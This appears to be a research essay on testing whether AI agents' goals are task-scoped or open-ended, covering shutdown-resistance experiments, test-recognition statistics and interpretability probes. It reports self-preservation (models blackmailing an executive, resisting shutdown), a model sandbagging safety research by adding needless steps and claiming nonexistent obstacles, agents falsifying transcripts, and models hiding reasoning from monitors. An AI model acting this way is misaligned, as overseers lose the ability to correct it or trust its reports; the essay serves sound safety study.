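Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

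Part of the improvement came from clearing up a misunderstanding. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown, so the clearer prompt also explained what to do. The strict scoring had counted those attempts to comply as failures.

The last row of the table matters most for goal scope. An agent that valued staying switched on for its own sake, or for some later project, would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after handing in its answers. These models didn't resist, as one would expect if their goals covered only the problems. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent with an open-ended goal might let one machine shut down if other instances of its model carried on. Announcing the permanent replacement after the task would have been a stronger test, but the experimenters announced it only while the task was unfinished and the instructions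 were clear.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the results are also consistent with a mild preference for survival that gives way to clear orders. They did not test Grok 4, the most resistant of Palisade's models. In their tests, Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, which shows how much the results depend on wording. Thorstad concludes only that one study of one harmless task can't support predictions about catastrophes.

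A commenter on the post questioned whether scope matters much in such cases, arguing that if every new instance works out for itself that staying switched on helps with its current task, the risk is nearly the same as if the model had a single lasting goal. The reply was that goals people set in each session are much safer, because people can add constraints and rank them first. That is persuasive for agents that reliably obey such constraints, but the summer's break-ins suggest that agents under pressure from a hard task often don't.

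Another commenter pointed to an experiment whose results are poorly explained by eagerness to finish. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have shared their goals. This is better evidence of self-preservation than the maths problems provide. But some models seem to have distrusted the claim that the replacement shared their goals, or to have reasoned that their removal would hurt the company, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

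Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, recommend putting effort into ruling out rival explanations when building a test, since many motives can lead to the same action. *Model Incrimination* offers six practice environments for learning to tell bad intent from causes such as confusion. Both deal with explaining an action that already looks suspicious, which is a different problem from investigating an agent whose behaviour looks fine.

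### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a company tests an agent 3,000 times and never sees it act on a wider goal. If the true rate of such behaviour is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 cases in a million runs. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so the rate could be as high as 0.3% for Gemini, which had 1,000 clean runs, and 0.6% for o3, which had 500. To show that something happens less than once in a million runs, the company would need about three million clean runs.

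The calculation tends to set the limit too low, because test runs are rarely independent. In the recorded developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, four of the seven models never resisted in 3,000 runs each. But those runs came from only 50 sessions, each interrupted at ten points with six different messages. If a model always reacted the same way within a session, the 3,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to 5.8%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures.

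A limit also applies only under conditions like those of the test. One of the four models, Claude Fable 5, failed to comply with nearly a quarter of requests in a different set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the opposite concern about worrying results, which researchers usually find by searching for them. A high rate in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour doesn't show how common that behaviour is in ordinary use.

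### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. An agent with an open-ended goal would have a reason to act like a task-scoped agent whenever it suspected a test. Suppose it recognises 95% of tests and acts on its wider goal in 2% of the runs it believes are real. It would then show that goal in only 0.1% of tests, and 3,000 test runs would have about a one in twenty chance of missing it entirely. If they did miss it, a company would report an upper limit of 0.1% for behaviour that occurs in 2% of real runs.

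Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the maths experiment, Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. When the prompt had told Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown, this possibility came up in 89% of the runs where it didn't immediately comply. An escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game may reasonably treat the warning as part of the game. A model that disables a shutdown because it takes the warning as part of a puzzle might not resist a real shutdown.

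More realistic tests reduce both errors. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts built from standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The recorded developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request to stop and 0.79 after it. The request therefore made the sessions look more like an evaluation, but their score was still close to the 0.81 average for real transcripts in a comparison set. Anthropic's resampling of its security incidents was similarly realistic because it began from records of real events. However, the model under test may detect different clues from those the scoring models used.

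Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it is aware of being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear mentions in 1,680 transcripts, and point out that their search can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

### Scope that changes after the test

Most tests examine a model working alone on one job with a fresh context. The scope of its goals may change once it has a memory, leaves notes or exchanges messages with other instances. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their tests left out long-running memory and coordination between agents, among other things. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that the prompt supplied, so their results don't cover goals a model may have acquired in training.

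Suppose the developer's agent really is the test agent. After fixing the test, it writes a note in the project folder saying that this test must always pass. The next night's agent reads the note, treats it as an instruction, and adds a line telling its successors to undo any change that breaks the test. Each agent has a task-scoped goal, but after a month of such notes, the agents together protect the test indefinitely, even against colleagues who want to remove it. Evaluating any single agent would not have revealed this. Messages can widen a goal in the same way, and may have done so on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face.

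Developers could look for such changes by repeating the tests after weeks of use, once with the accumulated notes and messages and once without them. If an agent accepts worse odds tonight for a later gain only when it can read its notes, the wider goal depends on the notes, and deleting or editing them may remove it. If it accepts the trade either way, the source is more likely to be the weights or the standing instructions, though behaviour alone may not show which.

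## What a model's reasoning and internal states can show

The developer could also read her agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and if she has the weights, she could record its activations. She might learn something from either that she can't learn from the log of its actions. How much she can learn depends on how the network represents its goals.

### Clean and messy goals

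Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes two ways a system could be goal-directed. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has a distinct representation of its goal, which he calls the goal slot, and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" that works out how to get whatever the slot specifies. Changing the contents of the slot would make the same engine pursue a different goal. A system with *messy* goal-directedness pursues its goal through many habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each active only in certain circumstances, and has no goal slot. It is hard to say which of these parts are goals, which are beliefs and which are skills.

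Carlsmith treats the difference between explicit planning and habit as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle. People can plan for a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. He suggests that varied environments favour explicit planning, while pressure to work quickly within a narrow range favours habits. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, even if those instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith therefore thinks that even somewhat superhuman AIs will plausibly still rely partly on habits.

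If the project agent is clean, an investigator could in principle find the slot and see that it refers to the project and has no end date. If the agent is messy, it might instead have habits of tidying nearby code and leaving notes for later, and a reluctance to leave any test failing. None of these refers to the project's future, but together they could keep the agent working for the project for years. The investigator could understand all of them without finding anything that specifies how far ahead the goal extends. A messy test agent might also have no represented end point, so failing to find one wouldn't distinguish it from a messy project agent.

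Carlsmith suggests, only as an intuition, that scheming may need a cleaner kind of goal-directedness. A schemer has to be ready to abandon its good behaviour when its plan requires it, which fixed habits would not allow. If he is right, the wide goals that people fear most are also the most likely to have a representation that someone could find. He also thinks researchers may be wrong to expect advanced networks to have coherent goals at all.

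### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to combine behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text picture of a square grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from fully open to maze-like.

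Arghal and colleagues compared each of the agent's moves with the best possible ones. The agent moved optimally 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Walls had a larger effect than grid size. Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was responding to the task rather than to quirks of a particular layout.

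The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. Of the agent's suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In other grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

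Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent went for the useless key because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress this association. An observer who knew only about the key might conclude that the agent was gathering resources for later, but that seems less likely, because nothing came after the grid for which it could have saved a key. This is a small example of messy goal-directedness, in which the agent mostly pursues the assigned goal but a habit sometimes diverts it.

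### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read one kind of information from a network's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind, the linear probe, using a network of three neurons as an example. A researcher records the activations while the network processes text about cats, and averages them to get, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and activations that point strongly in that direction suggest that the network is processing something about cats.

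In the grid task, linear probes correctly identified the contents of a square only 39.1% of the time on grids 11 squares across, while a probe using a small neural network managed 75.7%. The neural network probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but was much less accurate about walls.

Such a map can help explain the agent's mistakes. If the model's map places the goal one square too far to the left, a move that looks wrong on the real grid may be right on that map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good.

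They also tried to decode the agent's plan from the model's activations. A decoder took activations from just before the model began reasoning, or just after it finished, and predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones.

| What the researchers tried to read | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
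| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| The next five moves, all of them right | 7.3% | Lower |

After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to read from its activations, but its longer plan was harder to read. Arghal and colleagues think the model's representations shift from the general layout towards the choice it is about to make. Another possible explanation is that the model no longer needs to hold the whole plan in its activations, because it has written the plan down and can refer back to the text.

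The evidence for longer plans is weak. The decoder got five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But a decoder would also do much better than random guessing if it had learned only that an agent often moves several squares in a straight line.

Even a perfect decoder would not have revealed the scope of the agent's goal. The decoder was trained on the agent's moves in the grid, so it could predict only those moves and could not represent a preference about what happened after the agent reached the goal square. The overnight agents present the same problem. The test agent, the session agent and the project agent could all have the same plan for fixing the test, so finding that plan in their activations would confirm only that they were working on the test, which the developer already knew.

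Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the network *uses* it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching. They took activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved and inserted them into a run on the original grid. If the network relied on the map at the places where the probes had read it, the agent should have changed direction. Patching one layer at those places had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer together, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open. Xu and Rivera's classifier also read activations, so its results don't show that the network used the information either.

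### Searching for a goal that someone has hidden

In the grid, the researchers knew what goal the agent was supposed to have, but an auditor often doesn't know this about a model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing, which means checking a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. One way to test an auditing method is to deliberately train a model to have a bad tendency and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it.

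Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a test like this for a method that translates activations into English. It works with two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*.
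3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible.

A description can get a high reward only if it carries a lot of information about the activation. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool did better than those in the comparison conditions, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. This is useful for outside auditors, who may not have access to training data that could reveal a hidden objective. They still need the model's activations, which a customer who only sends prompts doesn't have.

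During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody had deliberately made misaligned, the method also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the numbers, and doesn't directly reward it for true ones.

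If the description of an activation mentions the project's success, that may not show how wide the agent's goal is. The project agent might produce such an activation because it cares about the project, but the test agent might produce one because it has just read a file about the project's plans. The project agent's wider goal might also be a standing disposition that nothing triggered overnight. In that case, the night's activations may show no sign of it, and an auditor would have to create a situation that triggered it.

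Success with planted objectives may also overstate how well auditing would work on goals that arise by accident. Researchers who plant an objective usually train one definite tendency into the model, so auditors have one thing to find. A goal that arose from many different training tasks could be much messier.

### How much the written reasoning is worth

Written reasoning is easier to use than activations, since anyone can read it. If the overnight agent writes that a change will also help next year's release, the developer has direct evidence that the agent has an interest in the project. But the agent may just be repeating what it thinks she wants.

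The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face depended on reasoning transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led it, wrote that not having them would have greatly hampered the investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the published reports never mention anyone examining the main model's activations, and that the investigators couldn't send it questions afterwards. The investigators also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. All of these changes were small, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones.

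What a model doesn't write is much weaker evidence than what it does write, and it is getting weaker. In an invented example, a project agent mentions the project's future on 30% of nights and a test agent on 1%. Each night without a mention multiplies the odds that the developer has the project agent by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so ten such nights cut the odds by a factor of about 32. If both agents wrote less and the rates fell to 3% and 0.1%, a single mention would be as strong a sign as before, but the developer would need about 118 nights without one to get as much evidence as ten gave before. If the project agent deliberately keeps its wider goal out of the text, the absence of mentions may not help her distinguish the two agents.

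Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested before it.

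These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model took, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning. But noticing that a password might be useful next month takes far less than 40 minutes of thought. A model that can solve competition problems without writing out its reasoning could probably weigh a later benefit without writing about it.

AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. That is mildly reassuring for overnight runs, which can be much longer. The result covers only models explicitly told to omit content, and AISI has no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI researchers warn that a model's control over its written reasoning doesn't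 prove that it intends to deceive. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. However, in one evaluation, OpenAI found that simply telling GPT-6 Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning shortened that reasoning.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals little about its motives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that, when working on AI safety, the model added needless steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. When they compared matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria if the task was presented as safety research and about 16% if it was presented as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

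A model might behave like this because it wants to influence how future AI systems turn out, which would be a very wide goal. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, prefers a simpler explanation, that the model finds the tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse openly. Such a model needn't care about anything beyond the current task. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits his explanation. The researchers could measure the effect but couldn't tell from the text which explanation was right.

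Developers can regain some visibility into a model's reasoning by using a smaller model with a long chain of thought. Инк reports that such a model can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain of thought. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computing power. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

### How far the tools for reading activations have come

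Astral Codex Ten recounts that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, first hoped to match each neuron with one concept, then in 2023 had success matching *combinations* of neurons with concepts. By 2025 many of those matches looked doubtful. A combination that had seemed to represent God, for instance, might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the matches for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

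Two leading teams have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems. It added that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and agents, and the overnight coding agent largely fits that description.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Another is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate its own four break-ins. Anthropic has also built monitors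 that rely on translating internal activity into text, and it runs them in its products. But Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can treat an alarm from one of these monitors as a reason to investigate, but a lack of alarms doesn't prove that her agent has a narrow goal.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Some researchers saw this as a historic advance, while others thought it was fine but overstated. Mowshowitz's own view is between the two.

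Cammarata calls such networks "clean", by which he means that their parts are legible, not that they have a goal slot. An investigator might know what every neuron in the messy project agent does and still have to work out what its habits would together lead it to do over a year. Legible parts would let the investigator attempt that calculation, and would make a goal slot easier to find if the network had one.

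### What an internal test of scope would need

An adequate experiment would first have to find a representation of the goal's end point, the event after which outcomes stop mattering to the agent. This representation is easy to confuse with those of other things the agent knows. All three agents can tell when the test has passed, when the developer considers the job finished and when the session is due to close, so a probe that detected any of these would give the same reading for each agent.

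Researchers could distinguish task-scoped from open-ended goals by training some models to pursue goals only for the current task, others for the session and others for a project with no end. They could then use a probe to look for a difference in the models' activations while they all did the same work. The difference would have to appear on new tasks and in models trained in other ways. Otherwise, the probe might only have learned to recognise the training data.

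The second requirement is that changing the representation changes what the agent does. For a related purpose, Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less inclined to think it was being tested. A test of scope could offer the test agent worse odds tonight in exchange for better odds next month, which it should refuse. If moving its represented end point to the end of next month makes it accept, the representation probably helps set the scope of its goal. The change should not affect its skill or persistence on tonight's work, and a random change of the same size should not make it accept the offer. The patching results from the grid suggest that this will be difficult, since a change in one place may have no effect even where a probe can read the information clearly.

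An open-ended goal is harder to confirm than a task-scoped one because it has no end point to find. If a tool finds no end point, the goal may be open-ended, or the tool may have missed it. A negative result would be stronger evidence if the same tool reliably found the end point in models known to have one. Even then, the agent's goal may just be messy, and the investigator would have to rely on its behaviour and what she knew about its training.

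No one seems to have published a test that meets both requirements. For now, tools that read or adjust a model's internal states may be most useful for improving behavioural tests. In the earlier example of an agent that recognises 95% of tests, only about three tests in 3,000 would reveal its wider goal. If adjusting its activations cut the recognition rate to 50% and changed nothing else, about 30 tests would reveal it, and the company would be very unlikely to miss them all.
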